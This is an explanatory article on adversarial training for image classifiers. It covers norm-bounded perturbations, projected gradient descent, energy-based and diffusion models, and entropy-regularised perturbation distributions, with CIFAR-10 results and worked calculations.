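# Generating adversarial training examples with diffusion and energy-based models under norm constraints

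## What are adversarial training, norm bounds and the generative models used with them?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered inputs. The usual algorithm is an optimiser that searches for the single worst alteration. Other methods draw the alteration at random from a probability distribution, using techniques from generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, and much of it comes from CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck".

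### Adversarial examples and norm balls

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images that a network misclassifies after a change too small to see. An algorithm computes the change from the network rather than choosing it at random. They also found that images made to fool one network often fooled others, even those trained on different images. The term has kept nearly the same meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the standard illustration, a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly next to a seemingly identical one that it mislabels.

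A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to these numbers. The perturbed image x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is small and the classifier gives x + δ a label other than the correct label y. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest norm they allow, and the inputs within ε of x make up the norm ball around x. This region is an ordinary ball in ℓ2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε in ℓ∞.

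The common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses both. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ budget lets every value change by up to eight levels.

These two budgets allow different sets of perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single number to change by half its range if the rest stay fixed, but only by about 2.3/255 each if the change is spread evenly. A score under one norm therefore can't be used as a score under the other.

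The budgets rest on the assumption that no change inside the ball alters what the picture shows. Croce and colleagues follow the literature in choosing ε with this in mind. They also call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, since many harmless changes to a photograph, such as a slight rotation, are large in both norms.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the rise is about 96m. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical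 shift is about 1.7m, some 55 times smaller. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

Their control experiment supports this. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Training on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel only reduced it to 86.2%, so plain noise is almost no defence. Any method that draws perturbations at random therefore has to strongly favour the harmful ones.

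### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let θ stand for the classifier's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The goal is to

minimise over θ the mean, over training pairs (x, y), of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

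The inner maximisation, in braces, holds the classifier fixed and searches the ball for the perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. In practice, the two alternate with each batch of images. An attack perturbs the images using the current weights, and the classifier then takes an ordinary training step on the results.

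Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. Write x′ for the current altered image. One attack step in the ℓ∞ norm is

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used, is older and needs less computation. It takes a single step from x itself, with α = ε.

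In a two-pixel example on the 0–255 scale, the original image is x = (120, 60), with ε = 8 and α = 2. After a few attack steps, x′ = (127, 57), a perturbation of (+7, −3), and the gradient at this point is (0.4, −0.3). Its signs are (+1, −1), so the next step moves x′ to (129, 55), a perturbation of (+9, −5). The first pixel's change exceeds ε by 1, so the projection reduces that pixel to 128 and leaves the second unchanged, giving x′ = (128, 55).

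The ℓ2 version changes both the step and the projection. The step uses the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, a variant that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists alongside the sign method. The gradient (0.4, −0.3) has length 0.5, so the direction is (0.8, −0.6), and a step of 2 takes the perturbation from (+7, −3) to (+8.6, −4.2), which has length of about 9.57. The projection multiplies the whole perturbation by 8/9.57, giving roughly (+7.19, −3.51), so both pixels change. Under either norm, the result has to be a valid image. If a pixel started at 250, a change of +8 would take it to 258, so the attack clips it to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

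For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2 at ε = 8. The resulting classifier was correct on 87.3% of unaltered test images. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget, was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. These three figures differ only because the attacks differ. Each is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because perturbations that an attack didn't try might still fool the classifier. For this reason, Croce and colleagues score every entry with the same fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack.

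Two more of Mądry's findings are relevant to replacing PGD with a sampler. At larger budgets, networks trained on one-step examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the networks overfitting to the restricted set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. So a typical image has many distinct perturbations with similarly high loss, and each run of PGD returns one of them.

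### Energy-based models and Langevin sampling

To draw perturbations at random and still favour the harmful ones, a method needs a distribution that it can shape. Energy-based models are the most direct way to write one down. Such a model assigns each input x a number, its energy E(x), and makes low-energy inputs more probable:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, or for short p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)).

Energy-based models are attractive because the energy can be the output of almost any neural network. The difficulty is computing Z, the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) explains that Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over every possible x, which has no usable formula when E is a neural network. An exact sum is also infeasible, because even with only 256 levels per value, it would need the energy of each of the 256³⁰⁷²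 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with about 7,400 digits.

Probability ratios and the score can both be computed without Z. Z cancels from any ratio, so an image with energy 3 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with energy 5. The score is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z doesn't depend on x, the score is −∇E(x), which one backward pass through the network computes.

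Langevin sampling needs nothing more than that gradient. It repeats the update

x ← x − η∇E(x) + σz,

where η is the step size, z is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and σ sets the noise scale. The gradient pulls x towards low energy and the noise keeps it from settling there. The textbook rule, as in Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, ties the constants together with σ = √(2η). Then, as the step size shrinks and the number of Langevin steps grows, the distribution of x approaches exp(−E(x))/Z.

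If η and σ are separate settings, a different distribution comes out, and a short calculation finds it. Let h = σ²/2. The noise term is then √(2h)·z, as in the textbook rule, and the gradient term η∇E(x) equals h times the gradient of 2ηE(x)/σ². The update is thus an ordinary Langevin step of size h for the energy 2ηE(x)/σ². Its small-step stationary law, the distribution that further steps leave unchanged, is

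p(x) ∝ exp(−2ηE(x)/σ²).

The ratio σ²/(2η) acts as a temperature that sets how widely the samples spread around the lowest-energy points. For example, with η = 1 and σ = 0.01, the sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−20,000·E(x)), and the sampler is barely distinguishable from plain gradient descent on the energy.

The law above is accurate only for small steps. For the one-dimensional energy E(x) = x²/2, the update can be solved exactly, and the samples have variance σ²/(2η − η²), where the law predicts σ²/(2η). The gap is about 5% at η = 0.1, but at η = 1 the true variance is double the predicted one. An accept-or-reject test after each step (the Metropolis–Hastings correction) removes the error, but Dai and Du note that many methods leave it out and run a fixed number of Langevin steps. Short runs also tend to end near where they began, which is a problem for generating varied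 new images but may help when the goal is to find points close to a given image.

PGD is closely related to Langevin sampling. If the energy is minus the classifier's loss, Langevin sampling without the noise is gradient ascent on the loss. Applying the sign function to the gradient and adding the projection step turns it into PGD.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also generates by following a score, but it learns the score at many noise levels. Training starts by spoiling data. Take a real image x₀ and mix in Gaussian noise z:

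xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜz,

where t indexes the noise level, aₜ shrinks as t grows and σₜ rises. (This σₜ is the noise already in the image, a separate quantity from the Langevin σ.) Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 levels. On their schedule, level 100 keeps about 0.95 of the image's amplitude under noise of standard deviation 0.32. By level 500 the image is down to 0.28 under noise of 0.96, and at level 1,000 it is down to 0.006, which leaves practically pure noise.

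A neural network, the denoiser, then learns to undo this. It takes xₜ and t as inputs and outputs a guess ẑ(xₜ, t) at the noise z, and training minimises the squared error of the guess. To generate an image, the sampler begins with pure noise and works down through the levels. One denoising step in Ho and colleagues' sampler is

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − (βₜ/σₜ)·ẑ(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ·z,

where βₜ is the small amount of noise variance that separates level t from level t − 1. The step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise, except at the very end. A full sample takes 1,000 such steps, each with one pass through the network.

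This resembles Langevin sampling, as Ho and colleagues pointed out, because of an identity known as Tweedie's formula. Let pₜ be the distribution of images at noise level t. Its score at a noisy image x is (aₜ·x̂₀ − x)/σₜ², where x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability given x. The score therefore points from the noisy image towards this average, scaled by aₜ, and the ideal noise prediction is the score times −σₜ. A network that has learned to remove noise has thus learned the score at every noise level without an explicit energy function. Dai and Du accordingly interpret a diffusion model as a sequence of energy-based models, very smooth at high noise and sharp at low noise. However, the network outputs a direction and no energy value, so the sampler can't compare the probabilities of two images or run the accept-or-reject test.

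Guidance steers generation by adding a gradient to the score. In classifier guidance, this is w times the gradient of log pₜ(y | x), where w is a weight and pₜ(y | x) is the probability of the wanted class y, given by a classifier trained on noisy images. Adding gradients of log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the target becomes pₜ(x)·pₜ(y | x)ʷ. At w = 1, this is the ordinary distribution of images of class y. A larger w gives more typical and less varied images. Classifier-free guidance gets the same effect without a separate classifier by using the difference between noise predictions made with and without the class label. With either method, the usual sampler only approximates its target, because adding noise to a product of distributions is not the same as multiplying the noised distributions.

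The extra gradient can also pull a sample towards a particular image. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) combined class guidance with a term that penalises distance from a given CIFAR-10 picture. This produced pictures that were close to the original but showed a different class. Ordinary classifiers mostly assigned them to the new class, correctly, while adversarially trained classifiers did very badly and tended to keep the old label. These pictures are counterfactual rather than adversarial examples, because the right answer changed along with the picture. A penalty of this kind also doesn't guarantee that a sample lands inside a chosen norm ball. To produce adversarial examples in the strict sense, a diffusion method needs extra measures to keep the true label fixed and enforce the bound.

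Papers on image generators usually grade them by Fréchet inception distance (FID). The calculation passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a fixed image-recognition network, Inception, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then summarises each set of features by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, as if the features were Gaussian, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

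A lower FID is better. The covariance term penalises a generator that produces only a few distinct images, however good they look. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 when energy-based models scored about 38, which partly explains why diffusion models took over as image generators. The same model scores 5.24 when the reference set is the test images instead of the training images, so FIDs are comparable only when the reference sets match. FID is computed over a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure whether a particular image labelled "frog" shows a frog, and a classifier trained on that image learns to predict the label even if it is wrong.

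### Two different jobs for a generative model

Papers that combine generative models with adversarial training use the models for one of two jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

One use of a generative model is to sample the perturbation itself. The method starts from a real training image x with label y, samples a point x + δ inside the norm ball of radius ε around x, and keeps the label y. It can sample by Langevin steps, guided denoising, or a single pass through a network trained to output perturbations, often with an entropy term to keep its outputs varied. This sampling replaces the inner maximisation in the min-max objective.

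The generator's other job is to supply new training images, which need not lie near any real one. Each image's label is either the class the generator was conditioned on or the output of a separate classifier. PGD then perturbs these images as it would photographs, so the inner maximisation is unchanged and only the set of pairs (x, y) in the mean differs. The budget ε limits PGD's perturbations but not the generator's output. In an early example from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, the third-placed CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 in 2021 had trained on added synthetic images, with no outside photographs, and reached a robust accuracy of 64.58%. The top entry, which used outside data, reached 66.56%.

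A sampler that replaces PGD runs inside the training loop, for every image on every pass through the data. PGD needs perhaps seven gradient computations per image, so a sampler that took a thousand denoising steps would be far too slow. A generator of new images can run once, before training, so its speed matters much less. Evidence that one of these methods works also doesn't show that the other does. If a classifier grows more robust after training on a million generated images, the most likely reason is that it had more images, and the result doesn't show whether sampled perturbations are better to train on than the ones PGD finds.

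## Why draw a distribution of perturbations, and what does maximising entropy add?

PGD gives the classifier one perturbation per image at each training step. A sampler gives a different perturbation on every draw, so we must choose a distribution to draw from. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed learning one for each training image. Their method, adversarial distributional training, seeks a distribution inside the norm ball that puts most of its probability on high-loss perturbations, and adds an entropy term to keep that distribution from shrinking to a point.

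### The argument against a single attack

Dong and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training can overfit a classifier to the attack it trains against, and that a single attack may explore the norm ball poorly.

Their CIFAR-10 tests support the first complaint, about overfitting, strongly for training with attacks that need little compute but only weakly for PGD training. Training on one-step examples failed in the way Mądry and colleagues had described, with a robust accuracy of 79.86% under the one-step attack and 0.12% under PGD with 20 attack steps. Feature scattering, a more elaborate defence, scored 70.85% under the same PGD attack and 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features. PGD training didn't have this problem. Its robust accuracy was 49.40% under the hardest single attack and 48.26% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly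 under all six attacks.

On the second complaint, Dong and colleagues attacked an ordinary network on 100 test images, once by PGD with random restarts and once by sampling from their learned distributions. The average ℓ2 distance between two perturbed versions of an image was 1.56 for PGD and 1.95 for the learned distributions. For comparison, two points drawn uniformly from the 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 image are typically 1.42 apart, and two random corners of that ball are 2.46 apart. PGD's end points were therefore already more spread out than uniform noise, which fits the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues. The learned samples were 25% further apart than PGD's, a real but moderate difference in diversity. If every pixel value were perturbed by +ε or −ε, a pair of perturbations would have opposite signs on 20% of the values for PGD and on 31% for the learned samples.

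### Why expected loss alone collapses to a point

For a fixed classifier and image x, L(δ) is the loss at x + δ. Ordinary adversarial training maximises L(δ) over perturbations δ in the norm ball, while the distributional version maximises the expected loss E_p[L(δ)] over distributions p confined to that ball.

On its own this change achieves nothing. An average can't exceed the maximum, so

E_p[L(δ)] ≤ max L(δ),

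with equality only when p puts all its probability on perturbations that reach the maximum. Suppose there are three candidate perturbations with losses 1, 2 and 3. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give an expected loss of 2.6, and moving everything onto the third candidate raises it to 3. The best distribution is a single point (or any mixture of points that tie exactly), and training on it is ordinary adversarial training.

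Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved this in a more general setting in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. An attack that knows the classifier gains nothing from randomness, even when the classifier chooses its predictions partly at random. Randomness helps when the attack must commit first and the classifier can then respond.

Their example has points on a line. Half the data is labelled "minus" and sits at 0, and the other half is labelled "plus" and sits at −1 or +1, equally often. The attack can move any point by up to 1. The defender chooses between two classifiers. The first answers "plus" only to the left of −½, and the second only to the right of ½. The attack moves every plus point to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. If it always moves the minus points to +1, the second classifier gets them wrong but the first doesn't, so a defender who knows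 this picks the first and errs on half the data. If the attack instead moves each minus point to −1 or +1 with equal probability, either classifier errs on three quarters of the data, and knowing the attack's strategy doesn't help the defender.

Adversarial training falls between these two cases. The attack is computed from the current weights, but the weights then change in response to it. A spread of perturbations could therefore be more useful for training than the single worst one, even though the inner maximisation alone gives no reason to prefer a spread. This argument is only suggestive, and the CIFAR-10 experiment by Meunier and colleagues randomised the classifier, not the perturbations. It gained a little over one percentage point of robust accuracy.

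### The entropy term and the distribution it produces

Dong and colleagues prevent the collapse by changing the inner objective to

J(p) = E_p[L(δ)] + λH(p), where H(p) = −E_p[log p(δ)].

H(p) is the entropy of the perturbation distribution p, and it is large when p spreads its probability over much of the ball. A point mass in a continuous space has an entropy of minus infinity, so it can no longer be the optimum when λ is above zero.

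The best p has a simple formula. Define

q(δ) = exp(L(δ)/λ) / Z, with Z the integral of exp(L(δ)/λ) over the ball.

Taking logarithms gives L(δ) = λ log q(δ) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective,

J(p) = λ log Z − λ·E_p[log p(δ) − log q(δ)].

The expectation on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. So the optimum is p = q, or

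p(δ) ∝ exp(L(δ)/λ) inside the ball, and zero outside.

This is an energy-based model whose energy is minus the loss, with λ as its temperature. It is also known as a Gibbs distribution. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, reached the same density from a different starting point, by penalising the divergence of p from the uniform distribution on the ball. That divergence is the logarithm of the ball's volume minus H(p), so the two penalties differ only by a constant. In their version the inner problem has the value

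λ log( average of exp(L(δ)/λ) over the ball ),

a smoothed maximum, which lies between the average loss and the largest loss.

As λ goes to 0, the density concentrates on the highest-loss perturbations and the smoothed maximum approaches the true one, which recovers ordinary adversarial training. As λ goes to infinity, the density becomes uniform and the smoothed maximum becomes the average loss. Training then amounts to adding random noise, which barely helped in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Any benefit from entropy must therefore come from intermediate values of λ.

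For the three candidates at λ = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72, e² ≈ 7.39 and e³ ≈ 20.09, which sum to 30.19. Dividing each weight by the sum gives the probabilities in the middle row.

| λ | Probability of loss 1 | Probability of loss 2 | Probability of loss 3 | Expected loss | Entropy | Smoothed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 3.00 | 0.0005 | 2.89 |
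| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.58 | 0.832 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 2.07 | 1.095 | 2.03 |

The largest possible entropy for three candidates is log 3 ≈ 1.099, so the bottom row is almost uniform.

Wang and colleagues also studied a quadratic penalty, which prevents collapse as entropy does. It makes the density proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold, and zero below that threshold. At a penalty weight of 1, the three candidates get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The quadratic penalty thus discards harmless perturbations entirely, while the entropy penalty always leaves them some probability. Wang and colleagues found the quadratic penalty more numerically stable when its weight is small, and recommend either penalty.

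### How λ depends on the number of pixels

With only three candidates, λ = 0.1 is a low temperature. In a ball with thousands of dimensions it can be a very high one, and a linear loss shows why. Suppose L(δ) = L₀ + g·δ, where g is the gradient. In the ℓ∞ ball the optimal density then splits into independent densities, one for each pixel value j:

p(δⱼ) ∝ exp(gⱼδⱼ/λ), for δⱼ between −ε and ε.

The average of δⱼ is ε·(coth a − 1/a), where a = εgⱼ/λ. As a fraction of ε, this average therefore depends on λ relative to εgⱼ, the effect of a single pixel value, and not on the total rise in loss.

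If the worst corner of the ball raises the loss on a CIFAR-10 image by 3, and all 3,072 pixel values contribute equally, each contributes about 0.001. At λ = 0.01, a is then about 0.1, the average change is only 3% of ε, and a typical sample raises the loss by 0.1. Samples from this ball are therefore close to random noise, although at the same temperature a draw from three candidates would almost always be the worst one.

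A much smaller λ fixes this, as does the equivalent change of averaging the entropy over the pixel values instead of summing it. With averaging, λ = 0.01 keeps 99.7% of the possible rise in loss, λ = 0.1 keeps 97% and λ = 1 keeps 67%. A published value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the entropy was summed or averaged. Dong and colleagues set λ = 0.01 and wrote the entropy as a sum, but their learned distributions were about as damaging as PGD, which suggests that their code averaged it.

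Wang and colleagues proved a similar general result for small balls. When ε/λ is large, training on the optimal distribution roughly adds a penalty of ε times a norm of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss. In the ℓ∞ case, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and worst-case training has the same penalty. When ε/λ is small, the penalty depends on how much the loss varies along random directions. For ℓ∞ it is ε²‖g‖₂²/(6λ), where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. In the example above, with a summed entropy and λ = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.05, compared with 3 for worst-case training.

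### Three ways to represent the distribution

We have a formula for the optimal density but still need a way to sample from it. One could draw perturbations uniformly from the ball and weight each by exp(L(δ)/λ), but the error bound that Meunier and colleagues proved for this estimate contains the factor exp(M/λ), where M is the largest possible loss. For M = 3 and λ = 0.1, this factor is about 10¹³. The bound may be pessimistic, but nearly all random perturbations are harmless, so a uniform sampler would rarely find those with large weights. Langevin sampling instead follows the gradient towards them, and Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained on samples from a closely related density in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*. Dong and colleagues chose three kinds of distribution that are easy to sample and adjusted their parameters to raise J(p).

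The simplest is a separate Gaussian for each image, squashed to fit the ball. Every pixel value has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the sampler computes

δ = ε·tanh(μ + σr), with r drawn from a standard Gaussian.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result stays in the ℓ∞ ball without projection. For example, with μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a draw of r = −0.4, tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.66, so at ε = 8/255 the pixel value rises by 5.3 of the 255 levels. For a fixed r, δ is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the algorithm can differentiate the loss through the sample and update both parameters by gradient ascent.

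The entropy has an exact formula for this family. It is the average over r of a sum with one term per pixel value:

r²/2 + ½ log 2π + log σ + log(1 − tanh²(μ + σr)) + log ε.

Only two parts of the entropy term depend on the parameters. The log σ part rewards a wide Gaussian. The tanh part penalises samples near the faces of the cube, where squashing crowds them together. The tanh part is 0 when μ + σr is 0, −0.87 when μ + σr is 1, and −2.65 when μ + σr is 2. The entropy term therefore pulls perturbations away from the edge of the ball, where the loss usually pushes them.

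Dong and colleagues ran seven ascent steps per image, averaging the gradient over five samples at each step. They used the Adam optimiser with its running averages switched off, so each step is close to PGD's sign step and moves each mean by about 0.3. A mean that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches 2.1 after seven steps. Since tanh(2.1) ≈ 0.97, the corresponding pixel value typically changes by 97% of ε.

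Fitting a new Gaussian to every image is slow, so the amortised version trains one generator network to predict the means and standard deviations for all images. The generator receives the image and two loss gradients, one computed at the image and the other at its one-step adversarial example, because earlier work had found that the image alone gave poor results. The generator and the classifier are trained simultaneously. The distribution is still a squashed Gaussian, so the same entropy formula applies.

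The implicit generator drops the Gaussian. It receives the image, the two gradients and 64 random numbers z, and outputs a perturbation directly. In principle this allows distributions of almost any shape, with arbitrary dependence between pixels. The price is that nobody can compute p(δ), so the entropy has no usable formula. Dong and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead:

H(p) ≥ E[log q(z | δ)] + constant.

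Here q is the output of a second network that predicts the random numbers z from the perturbation they produced. When different z give clearly different perturbations, these predictions are accurate and the bound is high. The bound is low when the generator returns the same perturbation for every z, because the perturbation then contains no information about z.

With any of these families, the classifier then takes an ordinary training step on samples from the learned distribution, as if that distribution were fixed. Dong and colleagues proved that this step uses the correct gradient when the inner search finds a unique optimum and the densities have no arbitrarily sharp peaks. Squashed Gaussians satisfy the condition on the densities if their parameters stay within fixed limits. The proof doesn't cover the implicit generator.

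### Results on CIFAR-10

The main 2020 comparison used the same Wide ResNet classifier for every method, with ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.01. "Overall" is the share of test images that were classified correctly under all six attacks.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 attack steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Per-image Gaussians | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
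| Amortised Gaussians | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Implicit generator | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

All three distributional methods beat PGD training by 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points, and none lost meaningful accuracy on unaltered images. They also beat it on CIFAR-100, where overall robust accuracy rose from 24.49% to between 26.80% and 27.13%, and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where it rose from 73.38% to between 74.13% and 75.55% at a budget of 4/255.

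The gains were smaller against a better-tuned baseline. Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a larger network and the training settings of a stronger PGD recipe. Under 100 attack steps, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy, and the three distributional methods reached 55.01%, 54.58% and 54.43%. The largest gain over PGD training under this attack fell from 2.3 points to 0.8, which was less than PGD training itself gained from the new recipe.

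These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the entropy term, because they also change the search method. The study of λ comes closer, using the amortised Gaussians on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Larger values gave distributions with more entropy. They also made classifiers more robust up to a point, beyond which robustness fell. This is as expected from the two limits, since at λ = 0 nothing prevents collapse and at high λ the samples lose their harmful direction. Nobody ran the same study on the other two families, so we don't know how much of their gain comes from entropy.

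A generator trained to output a single perturbation per image, with the same architecture and classifier, gave a robust accuracy of 47.14% under 100 attack steps, about four points less than either distributional generator. Under the one-step attack, however, it was the best of the three, at 65.50%. This is consistent with the classifier overfitting to a narrow set of perturbations. But Dong and colleagues had to reimplement the single-perturbation method and couldn't reproduce its published results, so the four-point gap may overstate the advantage of their own approach.

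### Why the most flexible generator didn't win

The implicit generator can represent far more distributions than a squashed Gaussian, yet it had the lowest overall score of the three. The scores differ by at most 0.75 points, however, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point on each figure. The implicit generator was slightly ahead under PGD with 20 attack steps. Its much greater flexibility brought no visible gain, and this needs an explanation.

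Dong and colleagues suspect that a single generator lacks the capacity to find the right region of the ball for every image. Their attack tests give this some support. Against an ordinary network, perturbations from the per-image Gaussians left no test images correctly classified, while those from the amortised and implicit generators left 9.24% and 9.83% correctly classified. Against a PGD-trained network, the three methods performed nearly equally. Dong and colleagues also point out that the search for the best distribution ends in a local optimum, so a larger family needn't give a better result.

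The linear calculation suggests a further reason. If the loss is close to linear inside the ball, pixel values are independent under both the optimal density and the squashed Gaussian. Using a generator that can model dependence between pixels would then help little.

The implicit generator is also limited in the perturbations it can produce. The squashed Gaussian varies all 3,072 values independently, but the generator's output for a given image depends on only 64 random numbers, so its samples lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions. That surface has zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional space, so the entropy of the samples is minus infinity. The lower bound avoids this only because its derivation treats each output as a very narrow Gaussian of fixed width. Maximising the bound makes samples distinguishable from one another, which is a weaker requirement than spreading them over the ball.

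Later work has kept the distribution, but not necessarily the entropy term. In *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different group, also argue that training on one adversarial example per image overfits. Their method starts from the classifier's internal features for a PGD example. It samples random changes to the mean and spread of each feature channel, ranks them by how far they move the prediction from the one for a clean image, and uses the highest-ranked changes to shift the sampling distribution. The ε-ball limits the PGD example but not the altered features, which may not correspond to any image inside the ball. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods on four benchmarks. Since the method also changes the clean reference and adds a gradient penalty, the overall result doesn't show how much the distribution contributed.

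### Entropy of predictions instead of perturbations

A second line of work also maximises entropy while generating adversarial images, but it is the entropy of something else. Perturbation entropy describes how widely δ varies around one image. Prediction entropy describes how undecided the classifier is about a single input:

h(x) = −Σ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. The two can move independently. A very diverse set of perturbations may all produce confident predictions, and a single perturbation can leave the classifier completely undecided.

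Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, added prediction entropy to an existing method called adversarial data augmentation. The aim is a classifier that copes with new image styles and with corruptions such as blur, with no particular attack or norm bound in mind. For a training image x₀ with label y, the method looks for the image x that maximises

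L(θ, x, y) + β·h(x) − γ‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖²,

where z(x) is the classifier's internal representation of x. The last term discourages large changes in that representation. It is a soft penalty, so no norm ball limits the change in the pixels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the method took 15 gradient steps per image and added the results to the training set, and did this twice during training.

High loss and high prediction entropy are different goals. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 but the entropy is only 0.06, because the classifier is confidently wrong. At a probability of 0.5, both are 0.69. Without the entropy term, the confidently wrong image scores far higher. With entropy weighted by β = 10, the value Zhao and colleagues used for most of their CIFAR networks, the confidently wrong image scores 5.2 and the undecided one 7.6, before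 the distance penalty. A large β therefore moves the search away from confident mistakes and towards images near the decision boundary.

Zhao and colleagues derived the entropy term from the information bottleneck, a principle by which a good representation Z keeps what is useful for predicting the label and discards the rest of the input X. The amount kept is the mutual information I(X; Z). Training tries to make it small, so they reasoned that a hard example should make it large. They couldn't compute I(X; Z) directly, but the predicted class Ŷ depends on X only through Z, so

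I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X).

If the network maps each input to exactly one class, then H(Ŷ | X) = 0 and the bound is H(Ŷ), the entropy of the predicted classes over the whole dataset. They approximated H(Ŷ) by averaging h(x) over the images.

The last step is doubtful. A classifier that is correct and certain about every image in a balanced ten-class dataset has H(Ŷ) = log 10 ≈ 2.30, but its average h(x) is 0. If the classifier's output probabilities define the distribution of Ŷ, the average of h(x) is H(Ŷ | X), which the derivation has just set to zero and which enters the bound with a minus sign. The derivation is therefore better as motivation than as proof, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

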